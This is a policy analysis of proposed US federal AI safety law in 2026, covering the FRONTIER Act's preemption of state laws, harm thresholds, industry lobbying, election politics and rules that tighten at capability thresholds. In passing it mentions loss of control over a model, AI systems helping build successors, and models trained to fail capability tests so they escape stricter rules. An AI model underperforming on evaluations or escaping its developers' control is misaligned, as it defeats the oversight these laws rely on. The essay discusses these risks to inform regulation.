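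On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), they then split most of the draft into 11 bills and put its safety rules in a separate one, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced that bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

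The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but it would last until Congress changed the law. At a debate in December, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI", criticising a three-year limit that he mistakenly thought was in the bill.

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Despite the word "new", Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (July 2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the kind of statute the section is aimed at.

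The displacement would also cover anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties would apply only to models above 10²⁶ operations. A state could not make the developer of a small but dangerous biological model disclose how it tested for catastrophic risks, even though that developer would have no duties under the federal law. The bill also sets no later starting date for Section 9, so state laws could lose their force as soon as it passed, up to a year before the first federal safety plans were due.

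Supporters of the bill want one set of rules. One of them, Representative Erin Houchin, said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the value of displacing three laws on catastrophic risk.

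Opponents reply that states act when Congress doesn't. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the discussion draft. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to strike down state protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia, who signed the letter, had introduced a bill to require safety plans and incident reports in Utah. It died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

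Congress has been wary of broadly preempting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but EPIC argues that a president has no power to invalidate them.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. The federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents, but a state that required a report within 24 hours could keep its rule. A state law with faster reporting but smaller fines would be harder to classify, because somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. Companies would still face different rules in different states,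 which they hoped to avoid.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic ask for binding rules

Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have asked for regulation, which is surprising because most companies resist it. In June, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026), and in September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Anthropic has drafted its own bill.

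Careful AI companies have an honest reason to want binding rules, since a law that applies to everyone stops them from losing sales to careless competitors. A national law could also save them money by replacing several state laws. According to Cato, Anthropic's draft would displace state laws only on issues the draft itself regulates, so Anthropic is asking for less relief than it would get from the single rulebook the industry is campaigning for.

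Critics suspect that the companies want rules their rivals can't afford. Suppose an audit costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.05% of sales for a company with $40 billion in annual sales, but 20% for one with $100 million. The FRONTIER Act limits this effect by requiring audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. For them, $20 million would be at most about 6% of an average year's AI spending. The Act's heaviest duties would fall on the richest companies, probably including OpenAI and Anthropic.

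The suspicion is more convincing when a rule favours one way of doing business. For example, a strict requirement that developers be able to switch off every copy of a model could amount to a ban on powerful open-weight models, because a company can install a kill switch on its own computers but can't switch off copies of weights it has published. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but the leading closed developers would also gain from it. Legislators should therefore get advice on the details from people who don't work for those developers, even when the general request for regulation is sincere.

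### Where to set the threshold

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but the Act also requires that the harm come from a single incident.

Cato likes this approach because a clear numerical threshold leaves officials less room to punish a company they dislike. But many smaller harms don't count, even if 3,000 separate attacks on clinics at $500,000 each add up to $1.5 billion.

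The threshold is also unclear, because officials have to predict harm before it happens. One model might be almost certain to injure 45 people, which is below the threshold, while another might have a 1% chance of killing 5,000. The FRONTIER Act covers the second model only if the risk is "foreseeable and material", and it doesn't say whether a 1% chance is enough.

Lowering the damage threshold to $10 million would cover a serious attack on one hospital, but it would also give officials an excuse to halt almost any widely used model. It would be better to set a low threshold for reporting and a high one for halting. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since a developer would have to report stolen weights or loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt.

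### Congress and the public in December 2026

The November midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January. They will be able to hold hearings and demand documents without Republican help. But to pass most bills, they would have to win over four Republicans in the Senate, where ending debate takes 60 votes. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, or about 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate.

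Cato expects the threat of a veto to favour narrow laws. Disclosure and outside audits have the best prospects. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, says both large developers and safety advocates already support them. Lawmakers still disagree about preemption. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, was more hopeful because voters are paying attention and states are passing their own laws.

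US public opinion favours more AI regulation. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. In an earlier Annenberg survey, 65%, including 53% of Republicans, said the government has done too little to regulate it, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, so some may have been thinking about electricity bills. None of these polls shows whether people would prefer an audit, a halt order or a ban.

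### Rules that tighten when a threshold is crossed

Congress could pass light rules now that tighten automatically when AI reaches a set level of capability. A developer might at first face only disclosure requirements, then need an outside audit once its model could take over a simulated company network, and permission for release once it could take over a well-defended one. A serious incident could also trigger stricter rules. This would ease Collingridge's problem, because legislators would settle the response in advance without having to guess when the danger will arrive.

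The FRONTIER Act adapts to changes in AI in some ways. If a model develops new abilities that make an earlier safety assessment wrong, the verifier must report this within seven days. But the official in charge could raise the computing threshold, not lower it, which is a mistake if developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and its developer would have no obligations under the bill. The European Commission can change its threshold in either direction and can also designate a model below it.

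One objection is that progress may come in jumps. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's models went from complete failure to complete success on AISI's Zero Energy test. A rule that tightened at a 50% success rate would have given no warning before the models fully had the ability. A lower trigger on an easier test would give more time but would cause more false alarms.

Tests are also imprecise. A model with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of reaching a 50% threshold by luck in 10 attempts, but only about a 3% chance in 100. A typical Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 100 attempts would cost about $17,000, which a government could afford. Part of the test would still have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models to fail it.

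Incident triggers tighten a rule only after somebody has been harmed. They can also give a company a reason to avoid looking closely at what its AI agents have been doing, or to hide what it finds, because reporting an incident will bring an audit or delay its next release. Heavy penalties for hiding an incident would help, as would protection for employees who report one.

Automatic rules could also burden developers long after a danger has passed. If most hospitals and utilities fixed the weaknesses a model could exploit, strict limits on that model would no longer make sense. The law should therefore specify what evidence would loosen the rules as well as what would tighten them.

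A threshold could also release money for defence. When a model first passed a difficult cyber test, the government could automatically pay for more CISA testers and for technicians at small utilities. The utilities could then repair their systems in the months before open-weight models could pass the same test. A false alarm would waste some of the money, but the utilities would still end up with tested backups and fewer old flaws.
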